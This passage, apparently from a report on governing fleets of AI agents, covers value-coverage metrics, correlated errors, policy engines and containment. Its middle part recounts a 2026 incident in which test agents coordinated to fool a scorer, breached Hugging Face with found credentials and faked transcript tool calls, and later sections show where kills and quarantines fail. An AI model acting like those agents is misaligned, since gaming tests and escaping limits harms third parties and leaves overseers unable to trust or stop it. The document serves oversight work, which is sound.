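Every measure improves even though staff have run no new checks and the agents behave as before. If anything, customers are worse off, because the insurer has dropped two promises to them.

Companies that develop models have the same incentive. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan, a researcher at GovAI, wants developers to report how well their models adhere to their model specs, the documents that describe how the models should behave. He acknowledges that the pressure to show adherence could lead developers to leave out difficult behaviours or describe them vaguely. He also proposes that developers publish, for each behaviour in a spec, either an evaluation or an explanation of why there is none. The insurer could do the same by keeping fair treatment on the card with a note that its check is still in development.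 It should also calculate coverage against a fixed list of values, so that a deleted value still counts as unchecked.

Splitting values can also inflate coverage. If the insurer replaced privacy with three narrower values that its existing tests already covered, coverage would rise from 55% to 68% (950 of 1,400 pairs). A document has no natural number of values. Three studies of OpenAI's Model Spec, not all of the same version, divided it into 46 statements, 225 clauses and 197 tenets.

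### The limits of test coverage in software

Software engineers have used this kind of measure for longer. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during testing, and branch coverage is the share of its alternative paths, such as the two outcomes of an "if". *AgentDV* (2026), which uses AI to test hardware designs, reports both measures separately from the share of tests that pass.

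A test suite's pass rate can differ widely from its coverage, the share of the code it runs. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) describes a system for controlling what agents may do. All 1,116 of the system's software tests passed in the project's own records, but they ran only 68% of its statements and 62% of its branches. The paper calls coverage "a regression signal, not a reliability probability". Coverage can help developers notice when a change has broken something, but 68% coverage does not mean that the software works 68% of the time.

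Software can have full test coverage and still contain errors. Suppose a program should require a person's approval for any payment above £5,000, but a programmer has typed the limit as £50,000. A tester tries £100, which the program pays, and £60,000, which it sends for approval. Both results are correct and both branches have run, so branch coverage is 100%, but the program would still pay £20,000 without approval. Similarly, an agent might refuse to send a claim file to a stranger but send it to the policyholder's former husband, who knows her date of birth.

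An operator can also raise value coverage by deleting untested values from a card, which changes nothing that runs. Line coverage is harder to inflate this way because deleting untested lines may break the program, and somebody will probably notice.

An operator can also pick out its best results. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), which proposes a way to verify agent evaluations, separates two questions: whether someone can recompute a result from the stored evidence, and whether that evidence includes every run or only a favourable selection. If customer-112 had a 50% chance of passing each run of a privacy test, it would have a 97% chance of passing at least one of five runs. The insurer should commit in advance to the number of runs and keep them all. It should also record "inconclusive" as a separate result, as *ClaimReceipt* does, and not count it towards coverage.

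### How well models follow published values

Several research teams have built large-scale tests from published values. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) took 118 statements from guidelines by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, wrote 20 prompts for each with a model's help, and tested 16 models. They mainly measured whether each developer's models satisfied that developer's guidelines, with the same model judging its own answers. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64.

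The gaps between companies should be read with some caution. The researchers chose prompts that would produce both good and bad answers, so the scores do not estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Google's guidelines came from Sparrow, an older research system, and Chan notes it is unclear whether they still apply to the company's models. Self-judgement might also have inflated the scores, but scores averaged over three companies' judges were not very different.

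A badly worded value can make good conduct fail a check. For example, OpenAI's guidelines told models to try to prevent imminent harm but to give only generic advice, with a disclaimer about their lack of expertise. Most models did badly on this statement. In one case, the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which might have saved a life. An operator who saw only the failed check might have tried to correct the model instead of the flawed statement.

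OpenAI's test suite is probably the closest thing to value coverage in practice. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts for 225 clauses, covering every policy section of the Model Spec that concerns text. Each prompt has a short rubric explaining what counts as compliance. A model grades each answer five times from 1 to 7, and the answer counts as compliant if the median grade is at least 6. To validate the rubrics, people labelled sample answers as compliant or not and compared their labels with the grader's. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

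A test suite can cover every relevant section of a document even if the model fails more than a tenth of the prompts. Guo and Wolfe describe their suite, which has fewer than three prompts per clause, as a low-resolution view. Even if a model passed three independent prompts on a clause, its true violation rate in such situations could be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. If it passed 20, the number of prompts *SpecEval* used, the upper limit would still be 14%. Guo and Wolfe's suite also leaves out agentic settings and adversarial prompts, so an operator cannot assume that an agent built on GPT-5.4 Thinking will comply 87% of the time.

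Newer tests put models under more pressure. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* divides Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable tenets and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197, and tests models on them in adversarial multi-turn conversations. According to the online notes *Constitutional Adherence*, Anthropic's method concentrates on situations where its constitution calls for something different from what a generally well-behaved model would do. An investigating model studies 40 such areas and builds scenarios that force a choice. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model scored particularly high on adherence to the constitution, but this result comes from Anthropic's own audit.

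The insurer could borrow the idea of testing the points where its card departs from a model's usual habits. Most models would refuse to read a stranger's medical record aloud, so testing for that reveals little about the insurer's privacy rule. A more useful test would have a polite, distressed relative ask for the file with a good reason but no authorisation.

### When two declared values conflict

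Each of the insurer's checks so far covers only one value. Suppose two people share a policy, and one asks why the insurer rejected a claim when the reason is in the other's medical record. Being transparent about the reason would compromise the other person's privacy. A customer agent could have passed separate checks on transparency and privacy without anyone knowing what it would do in this case.

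Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, studied such conflicts by taking random pairs from the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues had collected and having models write requests that forced a choice between the two. They then gave the requests to 12 models from four companies. More than 70,000 of the about 300,000 requests led to substantially different behaviour across most of the models.

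In a check of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, all five failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios where they disagreed strongly. When models give very different answers and every answer breaks a rule, the rules may conflict. In one example, refusing a request broke the instruction to assume good intentions, and complying broke a safety rule.

If staff test each value only in cases without such conflicts, coverage can reach 100% while the agent's conduct in conflicts remains unknown. If they include conflicts but judge each value separately, full coverage may be impossible, because any answer to the joint policyholder would fail either the privacy check or the transparency check. Developers who adjust the agent to pass the privacy check might make it fail the transparency check, so staff would need to rerun both after every adjustment.

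The result may also depend on the judge. Zhang and colleagues asked three models to judge the same 5,000 responses against the Model Spec. One flagged 48.1% of them as problematic, and the other two flagged about 36%. Their overall agreement was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When a user asked how a bank assesses the risk of a loan, one judge accepted the answer as educational, while another called it financial advice without the necessary disclaimer. These models are now old, but better judges would not remove an ambiguity in the rules. The insurer's measured coverage could change simply because it replaced the judge.

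Models may favour one side of a conflict between values. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* tested three pairs of values on three models. The agents readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to abandon security or privacy. An attacker could exploit this by inventing a security concern to make an agent ignore a legitimate instruction. The study covered only coding agents and included limited work on causes, but it gives the insurer a reason to test each conflict in both directions. A customer agent that never lets transparency override privacy might refuse to explain any decision once a caller mentions data protection.

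The insurer has to decide how the agent should resolve a conflict between values before it can test one. Its card could state that privacy takes priority over transparency, and that the agent must pass the case to a person if it cannot give a useful explanation without revealing someone else's data. The insurer could then check whether the agent follows these rules when it handles the joint policyholder's question.

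The insurer should report conflict coverage separately. Its five values form ten pairs, and its current conflict coverage is 0 of 10. Ten pairs are manageable, but the number grows quickly with longer lists, and the 225 clauses in OpenAI's test suite form 25,200 pairs. An operator with a long card would have to start with the conflicts most likely to cause serious harm, and would also have to consider conflicts between two agents with different cards.

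## Failures that appear only across many agents

Each row of a fleet table describes one agent, so a fault spread thinly over many agents can leave every row looking acceptable. Suppose a hospital group changes its invoice form, and each of the insurer's 40 claims agents sends one of the new invoices to the wrong queue that day. Even if the monitor catches all 40 errors, each agent's record gains only one alert, which doesn't stand out because a faultless agent already collects about five false alarms a day. Yet 40 customers will wait for their money for the same reason, and probably another 40 the next day.

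Agents can also do harm when acceptable decisions add up to an unacceptable result, or when agents that should work separately start working together.

### Agents that err together

All 200 of the insurer's agents run on one model, so they are likely to share its weaknesses. Correlation, written r, measures how far their errors coincide. At 0, one agent's error gives no information about another's, and at 1 they always err together. If each agent errs on a share p of cases, and one agent has just erred on a case, the chance that another would err on the same case is:

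p + r(1 − p)

With p at 1%, that chance is 1% for independent agents, 10.9% at r = 0.1 and 50.5% at r = 0.5.

Correlation reduces the amount of evidence that a fleet provides. If one agent's result has variance σ², the average over n independent agents has variance σ²/n. When every pair of agents has correlation r, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. Dividing n by that factor gives the effective number, which is how many independent agents would give an equally uncertain average:

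effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation r | Effective number of 200 agents | Effective number of 10 payment agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 67 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 9.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding agents hardly helps, because the effective number of independent agents can never exceed 1 ÷ r. At r = 0.1, a fleet of 2,000 would be equivalent to just under ten independent agents.

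Correlation between the payment agents weakens the evidence from their combined clean record. At a correlation of r = 0.5, the ten agents provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent agents, so they need roughly 33 days instead of six to rule out a violation rate of 1 in 10,000.

Correlation also changes how failures are spread over time. Suppose each of the 200 agents has a 1% chance of a serious failure on any day. The insurer should expect two failures a day on average, whatever the correlation. If the agents are independent, a day with more than ten failures will almost never happen. If they always fail together, all 200 will fail on about one day in 100, and none will fail on the other days. The insurer would then have a 55% chance of seeing no failures in its first 60 days, and might conclude that the agents were safe.

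The insurer can estimate r by giving two agents the same test cases. Suppose each agent errs on 100 of 5,000 test claims, and both err on 30 of them. If their errors were independent, both would err on about two. When one agent errs, the other has a 30% chance of erring on the same claim, which gives an r of about 0.29. Staff should measure this on the insurer's own work, since two models might share a weakness with handwritten invoices but have different weaknesses with bank details. They can't use the models' overall rate of agreement instead, because it includes cases where both are right.

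If a pair built on different models has a much lower r, the insurer could divide important work between the two. An easier precaution is to move 20 agents to a new model a week before the rest, which limits how many can fail together at first. The monitor should also group alerts by cause as well as by agent. The 40 misdirected invoices are easy to spot when they are grouped as 40 alerts about one form, but would otherwise be hard to find among the claims agents' 200 or so daily false alarms.

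### Acceptable decisions that add up to discrimination

Agents that each follow a fair-looking rule can together treat a group unfairly. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) gives a short proof using a lending example. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has "thin files", meaning lenders have little information about its members. Each lending component estimates an applicant's creditworthiness and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. A local check then confirms that applicants with the same final score get the same decision.

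Suppose two applicants both have an estimated creditworthiness of 0.60, and the lender approves final scores of at least 0.45. The component multiplies each applicant's uncertainty by 0.3 and subtracts the result from the estimate. The applicant with a full file has an uncertainty of 0.30, scores 0.51 and gets the loan, while the applicant with a thin file has an uncertainty of 0.65, scores 0.405 and does not. The lender therefore approves fewer people with thin files, even though every component passes its check on every decision, because the check compares final scores, which already include the penalty.

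The paper also simulates 200 such components over 400 steps. They all grow more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses, and the gap between the groups' approval rates rises from 0.05 to 0.41 without any component violating the local check. When a control system monitors the gap and restricts the most cautious components, the gap stays at about 0.052. The components are simple formulas, not language models, and the control system receives the true gap without delay. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, who work at Santander's AI laboratory, say the sizes of these effects will not carry over to real banks.

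The proof is also less about fleets than its title suggests, because it involves only one component. An auditor could find the gap by comparing that component's approval rates for the two groups. The proof therefore shows that a check on procedure can miss an unfair outcome, which is important, but not that only a fleet-level check would find one.

A different example does need the whole fleet. Suppose 20 of the insurer's claims agents handle claims that arrive by post, and send 10% of them for fraud review. The other 20 handle online claims and send 2%. Within each queue, older and younger customers face the same review rate, so each agent would pass a fairness test on its own work. But 80% of older customers claim by post, compared with 20% of younger ones:

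| Customers | Calculation | Share sent for fraud review |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% | 8.4% |
| Younger | 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% | 3.6% |

The insurer can see this difference only by comparing total outcomes for the two queues. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as more fraud among postal claims, but someone has to notice it before they can ask why it exists.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose another fleet-level measure, which compares the mix of actions that agents take with the mix that the operator expects:

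M₂ = 1 − D ÷ ln 2

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is 0 when they are identical and ln 2 when they do not overlap, so M₂ ranges from 1 for identical distributions to 0 for distributions with no overlap. In a second simulation, behaviour first shifted among permitted actions and later towards a prohibited one. M₂ gave warning a median of 65 steps before behaviour reached the violation threshold, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that counted prohibited actions.

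The simulation favors M₂ because the agents in it change only their permitted actions, so a count of prohibited actions cannot rise. M₂ can also miss a harm that leaves the mix of actions unchanged. If the insurer's payment agents made their usual number of payments but sent them all to the wrong people, M₂ would stay at 1.

### Judging an action by what came before it

Some violations consist of steps that are harmless on their own. Reading a medical record may be part of an agent's job, and so may emailing an outside repair firm, but an agent that does both in succession may be leaking the record. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a formal way to catch such sequences, including those that involve several agents. Each of the operator's policies becomes a function:

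π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

The result is the probability that the next action would violate the policy. The function has four inputs:

- A is the agent, with its registered purpose and owner.
- P is the path so far, the steps the agent has already taken on this task.
- s\* is the action it proposes to take next.
- Σ is the shared state, a record of relevant facts about all the agents, such as which of them have read which kinds of data.

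Ordinary access control rules use only the agent's identity and the type of action. They can block an agent from sending email, but they cannot block email only when the agent has already read a medical record. A rule that also uses the agent's path, meaning the actions it has already taken, can do this.

Rules that cover several agents need the shared state. In one of the paper's examples, a bank must keep its advisory work separate from its trading. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each acts within its permissions, but the exchange may bring together information that the bank must keep apart. A policy that checks only one agent's path can't detect this. A policy with access to the shared state can find that the advisory agent has read restricted data and block the request.

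A program called a policy engine evaluates all the policies before each action and combines the results:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

Kaptein and colleagues describe v as the probability that the action violates at least one policy. That is correct only if violations of the different policies are independent. Suppose 20 policies each return 0.05. The formula gives 0.64, which might well be high enough to block the action. But if all 20 scores result from the same fact, such as an unfamiliar email address, the true probability could be as low as 0.05. Kaptein and colleagues warn that large sets of policies may block useful work in this way.

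The fleet-level aim is to complete as much useful work as possible while keeping the expected number of violations within a budget, B. Each task adds its value of v at the last step to that number. The aim includes useful work because an engine that blocked everything would cause no violations. If the insurer set B at 0.1 and each of its 200 agents had one task in progress, the average violation probability per task could be at most 0.0005.

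This budget does not protect against shared faults, because the expected number of violations can be the same whether agents fail separately or all at once. An expected 0.1 violations could mean a one-in-ten chance that a single agent breaks a rule, or a one-in-2,000 chance that all 200 do. The insurer would probably find the second much worse, so it should also limit the chance of many violations happening together.

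No experiments have tested the framework, and its authors have ties to Kyvvu, a company building a policy engine. They acknowledge that Kyvvu's scores indicate severity and have not yet been tested as probabilities, so nobody can currently say whether a fleet is within its budget. Kyvvu's shared state can also lag when many agents act at once, which is when an operator may need it most. An agent that can write and run code may also find a way around the engine.

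Kaptein and colleagues also assumed that agents were not planning around the system that governed them, which they called a reasonable but fragile assumption for the agents of March 2026. By July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents were studying how to fool an automated scorer.

### Comparing declared values in pairs

Mnemom's protocol takes a simpler approach to groups of agents by comparing the values on two agents' cards. An operator can repeat this for every pair in a fleet. A fleet of n agents has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 200 agents form 19,900, which a program can compare quickly. Some of these comparisons may be useful. For example, if one agent's card declares transparency and another's lists it as a conflicting value, the operator should find out before the two agents share a task.

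Comparing the cards would be almost useless for the insurer. All 200 declare the same five values, so all 19,900 pairs would match perfectly. The comparison would not reveal the misdirected invoices or the difference between older and younger customers.

A chain of agents can also be unsafe even when each pair in it looks safe. A customer agent may be allowed to share medical details with a claims agent, and the claims agent may be allowed to share its notes with a payment agent that writes to outside firms. Medical details could then pass through all three agents to an outside firm. Checking every group of three would mean 1,313,400 comparisons and could still miss a chain with four links. The insurer would do better to use the shared state to track where the medical details go.

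High compatibility may even add to the danger, since agents with the same aims have more reason to help one another break a rule.

### How 700 agents joined an attack

The clearest case of coordination is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a known software flaw, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research.

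Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not give access to the target. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of them noticed that it could leave short messages in an internal service that all the agents used to install software. It asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

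The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they wrongly expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers found by cheating, so they set up joint projects to fool it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents to run experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks, choosing agents that were near the end of their budgets. A fleet table might show such a recruit as just another failed run, even though its failure had given the other agents useful information.

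On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board. The agents were looking for records on Hugging Face that would show how the scorer worked. After one agent extracted data from a Hugging Face server the next morning, hundreds dropped other projects to help. Around 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% joined in, although METR found that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

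Shared faults were hard to separate from coordination in this case. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate. The agent that started the main board did not know that others had opened a different one five hours earlier, so copies of the same model had the same idea independently. Once they could communicate, one agent's discovery became available to all of them.

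### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day as METR's, shows that the agents' communication began two months before the attack and that some staff had seen signs of it:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | An agent in training left a note asking for a missing file, and others began leaving notes too | No response reported |
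| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw an agent use the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Agents scanned the internal network | An alert led responders to the test and the message board, but on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic brought the shared service down | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, and they took it offline |
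| 7–8 July | Tests resumed, and agents started a new board | No alert led to the discovery of the new board before the attack |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Agents attacked OpenAI's own systems | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to connect its agents with Hugging Face the next day |

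Hugging Face had therefore shut the agents out a week before OpenAI realised they were its own. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed some signals and failed to act on others. The alert of 27 June was one it failed to act on. OpenAI's responders knew about the message board, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp its significance in early July.

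Part of the failure was a lack of per-agent checks, so the incident is not a pure case of a fleet failing while every agent looks acceptable on its own. Many agents took actions that a competent monitor should have flagged individually, such as using other people's credentials. In preliminary experiments on some of the runs, OpenAI tested one of its customer safeguards, in which a second model reviews risky actions, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI had not applied this safeguard to the tests.

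Checks on individual agents can miss the early stages of a failure that involves many of them. A single note asking for a file looks trivial, but it is much more serious when dozens of supposedly isolated agents are answering one another.

### The signal that would have come sooner

The most useful metric would have been the number of isolated agents exchanging messages, which should have been zero. Tracking this number largely avoids false alarms, because the operator does not have to decide whether a particular message is harmful. An alert set at ten agents would have gone off within three hours of the first message on the main board, about 50 hours before agents first extracted data from Hugging Face.

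To produce this number, a monitor would have needed to read the shared service's records as well as each agent's trace. Those records held strong evidence. By 20 July, the part of the service that the agents used as a board contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million were pieces of messages and files. METR's initial impression was that less than 5% of the rest came from ordinary use. The monitor would also have needed to tell the agents apart, but until early July many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the service.

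Once a board exists, an operator should count serious messages separately, because the total can hide a growing problem. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant while the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

The operator could also ask what the agents in contact have in common. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. This suggests that agents looked for help because they had been given impossible tasks, a cause OpenAI could have removed. ExploitGym estimates that about 30–40% of its tasks are impossible.

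A measure like M₂ would probably have changed later. The share of agents on the board that were attacking Hugging Face rose from about 20% to over 90% on 11 July. That would be a large change in the mix of actions, but the attack was already under way by then.

OpenAI says that its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for, and METR did not assess it. Earlier detection might not have been enough, since OpenAI let the test continue after the 27 June alert, two weeks before the breach.

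### What the investigations could not establish

METR's evidence was unusually good. It had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and a copy of the main board, and it estimates that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on that board. But it examined almost nothing from before 7 July, and OpenAI's safeguards and response were outside its scope. It therefore cannot say whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

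The transcripts are not fully reliable. Agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain faked tool calls. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but it cannot rule out better ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's findings unless the two refer to different logs.

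There was too much material for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents involved. The model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-looking description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked another copy of the model to review the case, and that copy suggested the summary might have been too harsh, partly because the other agents had approved the change. METR found no specific case of the model lying but isn't confident it would have noticed one.

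The reports also differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many already believed their tasks had no legitimate solution. An operator that accepted OpenAI's account might hide the answers better, which would do little to stop agents that were trying to learn how the scorer worked.

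When OpenAI published its report, it had stopped all training of the research model but had not finished reviewing why its staff responded as they did. METR could not explain how the attack lost momentum. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including some of the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that an external process killed them. This was eight days before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

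## Containment states: restricting, pausing, quarantining, killing and resuming

When OpenAI took its agents' message board offline in early July 2026 and then resumed testing, the agents started a new board. The stop had worked, but whatever OpenAI changed before resuming did not prevent a repeat. An operator therefore needs to know what a stop covers and what has to change before an agent resumes.

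### What each state permits

Work towards a common set of containment states has barely begun. Wu et al. (2026), in *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks*, describe the need to constrain, correct and terminate agents in large networks, but their internet-draft only states the problem. The insurer could use these working definitions:

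| State | What the agent can still do | What the operator keeps | How the agent leaves the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything its card permits | Everything | The operator imposes a limit |
| Restricted | Part of what its card permits, such as looking up claims but not paying them | Memory, unfinished work and the credentials for the remaining tools | The operator lifts or tightens the limits |
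| Paused | Nothing new | Memory and unfinished work, with credentials suspended | The operator resumes it from the saved point or tightens the limits |
| Quarantined | Nothing that reaches a live system or another agent | Memory and unfinished work, as evidence; credentials revoked | An investigation ends in a restricted return or a kill |
| Killed | Nothing, because its process has ended | The trace and a copy of its memory; credentials revoked | It never does; a replacement is a new instance |

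Pausing and quarantining differ mainly in how far the operator trusts what the agent has already done. A paused agent can resume where it stopped. An operator that quarantines an agent treats the agent's memory and unfinished work as possibly corrupted, perhaps by instructions an attacker planted in an email.

Products use these names differently. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a framework for governing agents, escalates from slowing an agent's tool calls to pausing it, isolating it from sensitive resources, and finally killing it permanently. Cohorte AI's *Kill Switches*, the manual for a monitoring tool, describes a command that revives a killed agent.

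Cohorte AI's kill may not stop the agent. According to the manual, the stop is immediate, but the mechanism it describes makes the monitor reject the agent's events. The monitor no longer stores them or updates its measures, and the agent's code gets the same empty reply as before. Unless a developer has also written code that checks for the kill and ends the process, the agent could keep working without the monitor recording what it does.

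A quarantine can also be recorded without being enforced. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), a draft specification for its governance toolkit, requires a record of which agents are quarantined, why, and until when. But according to the draft, the toolkit's reference implementation does not yet enforce any quarantine restrictions, so a fleet table could list an agent as "quarantined" while it is working normally.

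The same draft defines restriction more concretely, as four privilege levels. By default, an agent at the standard level may run eight tools at once, make 20 requests a second and reach an approved list of network addresses. An agent at the lowest level may run two tools and make five requests a second, with no access to the network or to files. Readers of a fleet table learn little from the label "restricted" unless the table also lists limits like these.

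### Moving between states

The insurer also has to decide which changes of state to allow. It might adopt these rules, where each row is the agent's current state:

| From | To none | To restricted | To paused | To quarantined | To killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restricted | After review | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paused | Only if the pause was a mistake | After review | – | Yes | Yes |
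| Quarantined | No | After review and repair | No | – | Yes |
| Killed | No | No | No | No | – |

An agent can always move to a stricter containment state immediately, but it needs a review before moving to a looser one. A quarantined agent cannot move to the paused state, because someone might then resume its suspect work from the saved point. A replacement for a killed agent should start in the restricted state with a new identifier, so that it does not inherit the old agent's record.

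These rules have no timers, but Microsoft's draft sets a default quarantine of five minutes. It has an operation that processes expired quarantines, and it also lists an exceeded quarantine period as a reason to kill an agent. An operator should check what its software does when a quarantine expires, since an automatic release after five minutes would return an agent to work before most people could read its trace.

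A kill can also fail. Under Microsoft's draft, the kill switch calls code that ends the agent and, by default, waits five seconds for it to finish. If that code is missing, crashes or takes too long, the result must show that the agent was not terminated. But the draft also requires the kill switch to remove the agent from its list after every attempt, including failed ones. To try again, an operator might first have to re-register an agent that is still running. The fleet table should therefore show "kill requested" until a person or system confirms that the agent has ended.

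Killing an agent also requires a rule for its unfinished work. Microsoft's kill switch should first try to hand the agent's current steps to a substitute, which is useful if the agent was slow or broken. But if the insurer killed a payment agent for paying the wrong person, the substitute might complete the same payment.

### What happens to a single action

A containment state applies to an agent, whereas an enforcement mode determines what happens when a monitor objects to one action. Mnemom's agent records have a separate field for each, according to Glama. Suppose customer-112 is about to email a claim file to an address that does not match the insurer's records. Four modes would lead to different results:

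| Mode | What happens to the email |
|---|---|
| Off | Nothing checks it, and it goes out |
| Observe | The monitor records a violation, and the email goes out |
| Nudge | The monitor adds a warning to the agent's context, and the agent chooses whether to send the email |
| Enforce | The gateway holds or blocks the email |

A nudge, or inserted message, works only if the agent cooperates. *The Enforcement Gap*, a blog post by arksher on controlling agents, ranks nudges as the least reliable intervention because an agent that has drifted from its task may reason its way around them. The post also predicts that engineers will soon switch off a system that ends the session at every violation. It gives no data for this prediction, but the false-alarm figures for monitors make it plausible.

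An agent can be in any state under any mode. If customer-112 were not contained and the mode were enforce, the monitor would block this one email and the agent would go on to the next customer. The combination to avoid is a restriction that exists only on the alignment card while the mode is observe. If the insurer removed "send claim file" from customer-112's card and marked the agent as restricted, the monitor would record a violation when the agent sent the next file but would not stop it.

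### Where a stop takes hold

An operator can stop an agent in several places. The gateway can refuse its requests, the identity system can revoke its credentials, the host (the computer it runs on) can end its process, and the network can cut its traffic. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* recommends making each decision once and having every such place carry it out and report back. Each place misses something:

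| Hard case | Gateway | Identity system | Host | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A payment request that the bank has already accepted | Too late | Too late, unless the bank checks again before paying | Too late | Too late |
| Sub-agents | Refused only if the gateway links them to their parent | Stopped if revocation reaches their credentials | Those on other hosts continue | Those outside the cut continue |
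| A job scheduled on another system | Runs | Runs if it has its own credential | Runs | Runs if that system is outside the cut |
| Replicas of the agent | Refused if they share its identity | Stopped if they share its credential | Other copies continue | Copies elsewhere continue |
| An agent that avoids the gateway | Missed | Stopped wherever a system checks the credential | Stopped if the operator controls the host | Stopped if the cut covers its route |

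Requests already in flight are a problem even within the software frameworks that developers use to build agents. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop controls of six such frameworks, using small programs that involved no language model. In all six, an action could still take effect after the framework reported the run as cancelled.

Pauses for human approval also failed to stop some actions. In all five frameworks that can pause before an action, the pause held only the branch waiting for approval. If an agent asked for approval to close a claim and sent a payment in the same step, the payment would go out whatever the person decided. Khan also ran 1,000 randomly built workflows in one of the frameworks, LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the pause went ahead, and none of the 694 scheduled for later did.

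The leak depends on a model proposing both actions together. Live models triggered it in 215 of 1,200 runs, but on a more natural benchmark they made changes one at a time, which avoids the leak. Khan proposes a gate outside the framework that every action must pass before it affects anything. In the tests, the gate blocked all the measured failures and added about a millisecond to each change. It works only if the agent has no way around it, and it cannot recall an email already sent.

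To stop sub-agents, an operator needs a record of which agent started which. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) makes this record a condition of interrupting a group of agents. The identity system proposed by *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) can then help, because revoking a credential also invalidates every credential derived from it through delegation.

Cutting off everything an agent touched can stop work that should continue. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, consider a worker that serves two separate authorities. If pay-03 and pay-07 both use one agent to look up claims, revoking that agent because of pay-03 would also halt pay-07. Zhu and Wang would keep the shared agent running only if a recheck confirms that it has permission from a source other than pay-03.

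Their example of a job on another system is the most awkward case in the table. An agent reserves a transaction with an outside provider and queues a message to complete it. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's credential and sees its process end. The reports of all three are true, but another program can still complete the transaction because the queue has already accepted the message.

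Hosting software can undo a kill, because it often starts a new copy of a program when one ends. The insurer would have to switch off this automatic restart for any agent it kills. Cohorte AI warns that its own kills are lost when the monitor restarts, unless the operator has configured the monitor to save them.

If an agent avoids the gateway, as claims-08 may be doing, the insurer has to act at the host, the network or the systems the agent reaches. VirtusLab's *Containment*, documentation for a commercial product, describes sending all of an agent's traffic through one exit that the agent cannot configure. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so the agent must not be able to reach the control that stops it. NVIDIA's Sentry hardware design monitors agents from outside the host for this reason, and NVIDIA claims Sentry can quarantine an escaping agent within milliseconds,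 according to *Law at the Speed of AI*.

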